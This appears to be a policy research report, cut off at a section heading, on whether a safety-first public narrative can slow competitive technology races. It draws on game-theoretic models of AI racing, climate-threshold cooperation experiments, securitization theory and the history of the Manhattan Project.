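# Whether a safety-first public narrative can slow a competitive technology race before a catastrophe

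## The question and how to test it

In a technology race, each side speeds up development because it fears the other will get there first. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and many American officials and executives now describe artificial intelligence (AI) development in the United States and China as another such race. People inside these races often concede that the technology could do enormous harm, but say they cannot slow down while a rival presses on. The question is whether the competitors would slow down if officials and the public came to see the technology, rather than the rival, as the main danger, and whether that could happen before a disaster.

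One view is that a safety-first narrative could not slow a race, because races follow from incentives that only a disaster changes. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, tells Gilman about a conversation with the head of an AI company. The executive expects no government action before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and considers that the best case, since the alternative is something bigger and irreversible. Gilman attributes this to a prisoner's dilemma among the companies, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Russell is the only source for the remark and has not named the executive, and one insider's belief does not establish how governments behave.

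Experimental evidence supports the same view. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If real developers behave like this, they can fully understand the danger and still take the risk because competition makes it worth taking.

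Others hold that the incentives themselves depend on beliefs, which a new narrative could change. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would be self-defeating, and that restraint could be stable if each side trusted the other to hold back. According to the subtitle of the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the answer depends on whether one thinks the two countries are in an existential struggle.

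The experiment does not refute this second view, because its participants could respond to what their opponent had done. Governments often have to guess what a rival is doing, and the public story about the rival shapes their guess. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that a story of an AI race has taken hold in the United States, although China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that China may feel compelled to race if the story spreads. In that case, the belief that a race was under way would have created China's incentive to join it.

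### Terms

A technology race is broader than an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons against each other. The American and Soviet nuclear build-up was both. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy, but they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

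The competitors may be companies as well as states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races developed between companies, between companies with state backing, and between states directly. In most of the games, states raced through their companies. This matters when judging whether a race has slowed, because a government may show restraint while its firms keep racing.

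Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reject the word "race" for AI because they say AI competition has no finish line, and because knowledge about AI leaks and others quickly copy it. The definition used here still applies, since it requires only that each side speeds up out of fear of the other. But if leads are short-lived, a country would lose less by slowing down, because the penalty for giving up a lead would also be short-lived.

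A *race narrative* is a public account in which the main danger is that a rival wins. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). Such a narrative may be true or false, and it can spread even when there is no race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) was early in distinguishing the narrative from an actual race. It noted that both carry risks and proposed recasting the contest as global cooperation on safe AI.

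A *safety-first narrative* is a public account in which the main danger is the technology itself and all sides share that danger, so slowing down together counts as success. The closest one-sentence example is the statement that many leading AI experts signed in 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It includes the shared danger but doesn't mention slowing down, and fear of a technology does not by itself lead to restraint. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the danger of uncontrolled AI seriously and concluded in 2024 that the United States should race harder, because a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work, partly because it assumes that China would let the United States gain such a lead without going to war.

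A narrative is *dominant* when officials and the public take it for granted and opponents must argue against it. Transformer reports that many of the most influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley now treat the race with China as a fact. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the large technology firms, traces how the same idea grew from an occasional talking point into an institutional position backed by joint projects between government, the military and industry. A common sign of dominance is that opponents have to explain themselves. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in 2026 with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

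A *catastrophe* is a disaster of the kind the safety-first narrative warns of, large enough to harm all competitors. The examples are nuclear war and humanity's loss of control over AI systems more intelligent than itself. A *warning shot* is an accident, near miss or limited harm that shows the danger without being the catastrophe. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expects a warning shot in the form of a "blackout" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). Russell described a similar scenario to Gilman, in which hackers use AI to black out a whole country, or to shut down its banks and payments for weeks, and people die because hospitals and deliveries of medicine stop working.

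Both men cite Chernobyl. This report counts such an event as a warning shot because the competitors would survive it and could change course, although in everyday speech it would be a catastrophe. The boundary between a warning shot and a catastrophe is not sharp. By Russell's figures, Chernobyl killed around four thousand people and cost roughly a trillion dollars, while COVID killed twenty million and cost sixteen trillion. An engineered pathogen, which he also mentioned, could fall on either side.

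### Four levels of change

A race can seem to slow at four levels, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

1. What people say, in speeches, open letters, interviews and opinion polls.
2. What policy says, in official strategies, budget requests and published doctrine.
3. What treaties or rules require, with a penalty or an inspection for those who disobey.
4. What competitors build, and how fast: weapons in service, tests per year, AI models in training, money spent.

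Recent AI policy has examples of each level. At the first, more than 1,000 researchers at the leading AI companies signed a letter about enormous risk to humanity, as Russell recalled in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. At the second, by contrast, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. At the third, the United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. At the fourth, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres.

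Russell's racing analogy illustrates the difference between the first level and the third. Discussing a call by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development, Russell told NDTV that asking everyone to slow down is like track marshals waving a flag. He wants a barrier across the track that lifts only when a developer has shown that its system is safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines already must.

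A change in what people say is weak evidence of a change in what they build, partly because people can mean what they say and still carry on. Russell said in an earlier interview with NDTV that the leading chief executives admit the risk is enormous and say in private, "I wish I could stop". Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else did, but at the time Gilman was writing, nobody had agreed to stop. Amodei's company has also grown while he has been giving warnings. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that the new investors in Anthropic's stock market offering cannot complain that Amodei failed to warn them.

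People may also make claims about AI to raise money or sell products. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people can), and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Sceptics similarly regard warnings of extinction as advertising for a powerful product. Russell answers that Altman gave such warnings before OpenAI existed, when he had no money at stake. That is a fair reply to doubts about Altman's sincerity, but it leaves open whether the warnings affected what OpenAI went on to build.

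The same mismatch affects talk of racing. The American government speaks of beating China, yet it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. But the sales may also be consistent with racing, because some officials in the Trump administration define winning as getting the world to run on American technology, which includes selling chips to China. Under Biden, winning meant keeping the chips out of Chinese hands. A historian working only from speeches would have missed that the same slogan covered two opposite policies.

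Similar language can also produce different results in different governments. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, which have converged in how they talk about the dangers of AI while their governance practices have diverged. It attributes this to the way each bureaucracy translates the threat into its existing procedures.

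A rival also has no particular reason to believe what the other side says. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might lower the risk that an adversary attacks to prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. The measures work only if they are credible, and the adversary must expect them to last, if not forever, at least until the strategic situation has changed. A speech to a domestic audience is unlikely to create that expectation.

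Even binding orders can be brief. Three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access because tests had shown an alarming ability in cyberattacks. About two weeks later, Gilman adds, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. The third level therefore changed only temporarily. The order restricted access to a finished model, so it is poor evidence about how fast Anthropic was developing the next one.

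The first level is still relevant. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the race narrative works as a political tool, limiting regulation at home and reducing international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". Senator Ted Cruz used it this way in 2025 when he said America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. The effect may cross borders too. An American researcher who attended a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 reported that a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests how a story in one country could weaken advocates of restraint in another. A safety-first narrative might conceivably strengthen them in the same way.

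### Five questions for each case

The cases run from the 1940s to 2026 and involve very different technologies. Asking the same questions of each makes them easier to compare.

1. **What race was under way?** This includes whether the rival was racing at all. China's main AI strategy makes no reference to artificial general intelligence, and Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralize computing power, which a serious state programme would need. An outsider cannot rule out a secret effort on such evidence, but it should lower confidence that there is one.
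2. **Which story was dominant, and what challenged it?** A safety-first narrative may be popular among scientists and have no hold on the officials who decide.
3. **Which of the four levels changed?** A treaty against a weapon that nobody wants to build changes the third level and leaves the fourth where it was.
4. **When did the change come?** It may have come before any harm, after a warning shot or after a catastrophe. The executive in Russell's anecdote predicts that governments will not act in the first situation, so cases of that kind matter most.
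5. **What else could explain it?** The technology may have cost too much or had little military value. A new leader may have wanted a different policy for unrelated reasons. Or verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps its commitment, may have improved enough to make a deal safe.

The last question is usually the hardest. One possible explanation for the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that governments came to see nuclear weapons as a shared danger. One of the studies that Hatz reviews instead attributes the treaty to the superpowers' interests, since they had become vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can come to see a danger as shared because it has become vulnerable. To credit the narrative, we would want evidence that it influenced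 decision-makers before their interests shifted, or led them to do more than those interests required.

A few cases picked by historians cannot yield a success rate, because nobody has a full list of the races that might have happened, and the ones people quietly abandoned are the least likely to have left a record. Hatz collects related warnings from other scholars that history has no direct counterfactuals, that the nuclear precedent is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be biased. But a single well-documented case can disprove the universal claim that races end only after disaster. It does so if competitors slowed down before any catastrophe and cost, military value, leadership and verification do not explain why.

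## How a change of story could change a race

In theory, a safety-first narrative slows a race by changing what leaders believe. Their beliefs shape what they expect to gain or lose by racing, and they decide whether to race based on those expectations. If any of these steps fails, people can tell a new story and go on building as before.

Leaders' decisions to race depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, how much they think the winner would gain over the loser, and whether they expect the rival to hold back if they do. Leaders who accept a safety-first narrative also have grounds to think the rival has a reason to hold back, because both sides face the danger. It helps to consider these beliefs separately, because changing one is sometimes enough to stop a race and sometimes has no effect.

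### A worked example

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, two equally capable states must each choose whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and losing safely is worth 0. If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of getting the technology first later, so each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise wins. If both race, they take fewer precautions and the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, whoever causes it.

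| A state's expected payoff | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.1C |
| It races | 0.9 − 0.1C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

The 0.425 is half of the 85% chance that the race ends safely.

Comparing the two entries in each column shows what a state will do. If the rival pauses, racing is the better choice only when C is below 4 (0.9 − 0.1C > 0.5). If the rival races, racing is the better choice when C is below 8.5 (0.425 − 0.15C > −0.1C).

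When C is below 4, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. With C = 2, both race and get 0.125 each, though each would get 0.5 if both stopped.

Between 4 and 8.5 the game is an assurance game, in which a state prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. It is then stable for both states to pause or for both to race, since neither would gain by changing course alone. Above 8.5 a state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because joining in would add more danger than its chance of winning is worth.

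The technology and the accident risk are the same in all three ranges. The ranges differ only in what leaders believe about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and a story could change those beliefs.

In the middle range, the choice depends on trust. At C = 6, a state that pauses instead of racing gains 0.2 if the rival also pauses (0.5 rather than 0.3) and loses 0.125 if the rival races (−0.6 rather than −0.475). It should therefore pause if it thinks the rival is at least 38% likely to pause. This threshold falls as leaders fear the technology more, from about 64% at C = 5 to only 6% at C = 8.

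Realists in international relations, who hold that states look after their own power and security and cannot rely on each other's promises, would object that words are weak evidence of what a state will do. The example partly supports this. At C = 6, a state that secretly plans to race gets 0.3 if its rival pauses and −0.475 if its rival races, so it has good reason to announce a pause it does not intend to carry out. An honest state would make the same announcement, so the rival needs evidence that a cheat would find hard to fake, such as a halted test programme or inspectors on site.

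But a story can also change what a state wants for itself, and the objection doesn't apply to that. A state with C above 8.5 pauses even if it believes nothing its rival says. A state whose C has risen from 2 to 6 would join a pause that it would once have exploited, whether or not it has promised anything.

Other beliefs shift the thresholds too. If leaders come to think a catastrophe is twice as likely, at 20% with one racer and 30% with two, the thresholds fall from 4 and 8.5 to 1.5 and 3.5. They fall to 2.5 and about 5.7 if leaders keep the original risk estimates but decide that coming second would be tolerable, worth 0.3 instead of nothing. A story in which the loser of the race survives and trades with the winner would encourage restraint without making anyone more afraid of the technology.

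So far both states have had the same C. Suppose instead that one state has a C of 10 and the other a C of 2. The worried state pauses and the other races. The chance of catastrophe drops from 15% to 10%, but the less worried state will win the race, and critics in the worried state would be right to blame the pause. If the worried state had a C of 6, it would not pause, because it would know that its rival was going to race. A one-sided change of story therefore does not stop the race, and a moderate one may not change what either side builds.

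### Two models from 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, in response to critics who see a prisoner's dilemma between states. One critic, the Washington think tank the American Enterprise Institute, argued that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage. It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

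In their model, two states each race or pause, and the result depends on four quantities. Δ is the lead of the front-runner over the laggard. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). C is the cost of catastrophe, and σ is the uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology and how much capability it takes. If both states follow the same policy, the front-runner wins with probability

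P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe if it wins. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one. Racing against a pausing rival also multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. The front-runner prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

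C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The laggard's conditions are the same with P in place of 1 − P. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9, so there are three ranges, as in the worked example, but the middle one is wider. Roussel and colleagues call them Preemption (only a race is stable), Trust (a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable), and Safe Harmony (both states pause).

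The fourth strategic world, Subversion, requires a clear leader. If the leader has about a 95% chance of winning when both countries follow the same policy, the formulas imply that it pauses however small C is, because it can take precautions and still expect to win. The laggard sees a chance to overtake and races until C reaches about 3.9. A safety-first narrative therefore has to take hold in the country that is behind, where the temptation to gamble is greater.

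A smaller prize also helps here. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ with W at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less attractive to a state that cannot be confident it would win that way.

This result describes what follows if C is high. The model treats C as an objective fact and leaves differing beliefs about it to future work, so it cannot show that a story would raise C or that both sides would come to share it. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023 as evidence that the perceived cost is rising. These show changes in what people say and in official policy, but they don't measure how a head of government weighs a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

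The 15% risk is a rough figure drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and the thresholds depend on it. In the largest survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on this scale. The model also has each state choose only once and assumes that a pause removes all risk from the state that pauses, which a real moratorium might not achieve. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This is a reason to read the section on rising concern with some care, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

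*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company is not ahead of safety research. Once it moves ahead, both companies face a hazard (a chance per unit of time) of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Companies are racing when they develop at full speed, and pacing when, in the long run, they advance only as fast as safety research.

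A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarizing the risk of racing from a point where capability and safety are equal.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing. The extra growth that both enjoy by racing is worth more to them than the danger.
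- If it lies between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each company's best course depends on what it expects from the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium and unconditional racing does not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a company that never slows.

In one of their numerical examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both paced. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once, and that difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

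The model also shows why it matters that rivals can see each other's work. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a system internally and releasing it, during which the other company cannot see it. A company that cheats can race unseen for that long and keep its lead after it is discovered. At intermediate hazard, pacing survives only if the delay is shorter than a critical length. At high hazard, it survives any delay, because racing is no longer worth it even in secret. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. This answers the realist better than any promise could, because at intermediate hazard the companies keep to a pacing agreement when they expect a rival to see a breach soon and start racing in response.

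Faster safety research and more patient companies both make pacing more likely. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because existing systems would stay dangerous throughout a long wait and the company would lose growth. A change of story could therefore be too late to produce a pause even if it came before any catastrophe.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know the hazard, that safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, and that no third company can enter. The companies in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their own profits. If they also cared about everyone else's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments have aims besides profit, and the model leaves out the fear of domination that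 drives most race narratives.

In the model of states, a story must convince leaders that a catastrophe would be very bad, while in the model of companies it must convince executives that one is likely. Both models have a wide middle range in which fear of the technology makes restraint possible but not certain.

### Whether fear of disaster produces cooperation

In both models the players know how dangerous racing is, but real competitors usually do not know where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany.

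The students played in groups of ten for real money. Each could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common effort. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1.00 each. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15, which stood for the catastrophe. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, knowing that neither was binding.

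When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight out of ten groups reached it. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. When the loss was fixed but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, cooperation collapsed. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, with or without an uncertain loss. It was at least 80% likely in the other four, which all lost on the spin of a wheel.

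So uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold at which it began was ruinous. A follow-up experiment made the reason explicit. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so a player who expects the others to do their share will buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only €0.75. The break-even range is 15.8 chips. A narrower range makes the game a coordination game and a wider one makes it a prisoner's dilemma, although the catastrophe costs each player €15 in both.

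Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested that prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges and ten groups for each. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges appear to come from the earlier experiment, so adding this experiment's 500 students to the original 400 would probably count some students twice.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
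|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

The last column is the best evidence here on whether players do what they say they will. Pledges were non-binding in every group, and players kept them when it was in their interest and mostly broke them when it was not. Players facing the widest range of possible thresholds pledged about 16 chips each, slightly more than the 15 pledged by players who knew the threshold, but then gave about half of what they had pledged. An observer who saw only the pledges would have expected these groups to do best.

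Fear did increase contributions, but not by enough to avert the danger. Groups facing the widest range still contributed 77 chips on average, although purely self-interested players were predicted to contribute none. The low price of the first ten chips probably explains part of this, since many players bought exactly ten. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, cite other work in which an uncertain threshold produced more cooperation than no threshold.

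Hurlstone and colleagues also tested something close to a warning shot. They had 240 people at the University of Western Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what they had left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of those groups were told, without advance notice, that the range had narrowed.

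By the end, nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold had given at least $120, compared with three of the groups that received no warning. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 barely helped, with four groups reaching $120. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven groups reached $120. Contributions after this warning were clearly higher than in groups without one, but ten groups were too few to establish that the precise warning raised the success rate. Only two of the ten gave the $132, or $22 a player, that would have made them completely safe.

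These findings suggest that a safety-first narrative about a technology race needs a fairly definite account of where the danger begins, as well as a frightening disaster. Nobody can yet say at what level of capability people would lose control of superintelligence. By analogy with the experiments, competitors who agree that a dangerous threshold exists but disagree about where it is may make generous pledges and then do less than they promised. A warning shot would help more if it showed how close the threshold was than if it only confirmed that one existed.

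The comparison is limited because the players were mostly students with small sums at stake, and nobody could win by defecting. They were tempted to let others pay, but they had no hostile winner to fear, and that fear would presumably make restraint harder. Real states and companies, however, can watch each other for years and retaliate, which players in the one-round games could not do.

Communication can do more than these results suggest. In an earlier study that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, non-binding pledges greatly improved the chances of success for groups with rich and poor members, because the rich could signal that they would make up for having given less at the start. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped cooperative players persevere when their group was falling behind but had no effect on committed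 free riders. A safety-first narrative may likewise encourage the governments that already want restraint but fail to persuade the one that does not.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should change incentives directly instead of relying on fear. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile for each country as long as the others joined.

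### How stories take hold among great powers

The games take beliefs as given, so we need accounts of politics to explain where those beliefs come from and why officials accept one story over another.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of its ambition to lead the world in AI. The worked example quantifies the worry of Rendall and colleagues that talk of a race could draw China into one. At C = 6, two states that expect restraint will both pause. If a race narrative convinces each that the chance of the other pausing is below 38%, both will race, even if neither is lying or greedy. Each will then see the other racing and conclude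 that the narrative was right.

In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, the editors likewise think that the accuracy of the phrase "arms race" matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling. The war historian Lawrence Freedman, a contributor, adds that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as firmly as any real threat, as the American alarm over a supposed "missile gap" in the late 1950s suggests. This limits what a change of story between governments can achieve. A president who privately believes that the rival country would pause may still race, because an opponent at home would call a pause surrender.

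Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who died in 2023, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why great powers so often fail to act together against dangers to everyone. The memorial page *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reproduces its abstract. Sears built on securitization theory, which studies how leaders get an audience to accept something as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Macrosecuritization is the same process applied to protecting all of humanity. No world body has the authority to declare such an emergency and act on it, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree.

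Sears described two competing stories. In "humanity securitization" the threat is to everyone, and in "national securitization" it comes from another state. He proposed that three conditions decide which prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the domestic influence and interests of the people promoting each story, and political leaders' own beliefs about the threat. When the conditions favour the national story, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the catastrophe, and macrosecuritization fails. He tested this on the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

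The conditions fit the game fairly well. Leaders' beliefs correspond to C and to their estimate of the rival, and an unstable balance of power increases the prize for winning. The game has no counterpart to domestic advocates' influence, which may explain why the same evidence of danger raises C for one government but not for another.

Sears held that a shared story can make agreement among the great powers possible. But a stable balance of power, or better relations between them, might produce both the story and the agreement. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) discusses nuclear disarmament and calls for restoring great-power relations as part of any move towards "common security". If relations have to improve first, a safety-first narrative comes after the improvement and does little to cause it.

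Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, also argued that treating dangers to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposed a separate policy framework centred on humankind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are wary of this approach because the language of security developed around sovereign states and tends to divide the world into "us" and "them". Whoever speaks for humanity also decides what humanity needs, and a powerful state could present its own interests as everyone's while claiming emergency powers to pursue them.

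This is a practical difficulty for a safety-first narrative as well as a moral one. If a government leading in a technology announces that the technology is too dangerous for anyone to develop further, its rival may see the announcement as an attempt to freeze the race while the rival is behind. In the game's terms, the announcement is meant to raise the rival's C, but it may only lower the rival's trust. The same warning would be more convincing from a state that was giving up a lead, or from scientists on both sides who had reached the same conclusion independently.

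Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives a more hopeful account of how ideas spread between states. It describes three stages in the life of a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour. First, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade an initial group of governments to adopt the norm. Once enough have joined, roughly a third of all states by the paper's estimate, a cascade follows in which others adopt it largely because they care about their reputation and want to belong. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it, much as they do with a dominant narrative.

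This theory is hard to apply to a technology race between two powers, because there may be nobody to start a cascade among the states that count. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and in a two-sided race both competitors are critical. A hundred other governments could condemn the technology without changing the pace of development. They could still penalize the competitors through lost trade, lost allies or a damaged reputation, and such penalties affect a government's choice even if its leaders never come to fear the technology.

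## Races against a rival who was not racing: the German bomb and the missile gap

If beliefs drive a race, a government may race a rival that is not racing. The United States did this twice in twenty years. During the Second World War it built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany was building one, but Germany had decided not to. In the late 1950s it rushed to catch up with a Soviet missile force that barely existed. Americans discovered both mistakes while the work was still under way, so the two cases also show whether correcting a false race narrative slows a race.

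### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years, but in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) attributes the change to fear that Hitler alone would have the bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard saw no reason to expect Germany to lose its lead. Belfield relies mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategist who took part in the later missile build-up.

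Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool in 1939, had the same worry. The Independent quotes him recalling that he first tried to put the whole thing out of his mind. "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice," he wrote. He later joined the British scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project was designing the bomb.

Roosevelt approved the American bomb programme in October 1941, and in its peak year it cost 0.4% of American GDP. Germany decided against a similar programme in June 1942. Its armaments chief, Albert Speer, and its nuclear physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other arms production needed the raw materials and workers. Belfield adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. But the practical reasons are enough to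 explain the decision, and Belfield's own timeline includes only those, so the case does not show that a government held back for fear of the technology itself.

From the middle of 1942, the United States was racing alone. Rotblat came to doubt that the Germans would build a bomb first, but according to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he kept working because he could not rule out a German shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, no other scientist resigned for that reason.

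*Rotblat Account* describes why the others stayed. The reason Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let someone else decide how to use the bomb. This is one man's impression, and he is not a neutral judge because he left the project himself. Still, none of the reasons he lists for staying depended on Germany, although he says that many of these scientists had joined mainly because of it.

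Few of Rotblat's colleagues heard his case for leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier of spying accusations against him. Rotblat showed that it was worthless, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was going, so Rotblat said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

The government had other uses for the bomb by then. It was still fighting Japan, and Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. If Groves meant it, news about the German bomb program could not have changed his mind.

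In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, Szilard and other scientists on the project sent President Truman a petition with seventy signatures. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender. They also warned that if rival powers had such weapons without controls, every nation's cities would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". This was a safety-first narrative, and postwar plans for international control started from the same fear. The petition came three years after the German decision and a few weeks before Hiroshima, and Secretary of State James Byrnes kept it from reaching Truman.

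Belfield estimates that the fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He reasons that the United States would have found the cost hard to justify in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union tested a bomb as early as 1949 only because its spies had copied so much from the Manhattan Project. Nobody can check this estimate, and it assumes that no government would have paid for the bomb after the war, which the Cold War gives some reason to doubt.

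### Sputnik and the missile gap

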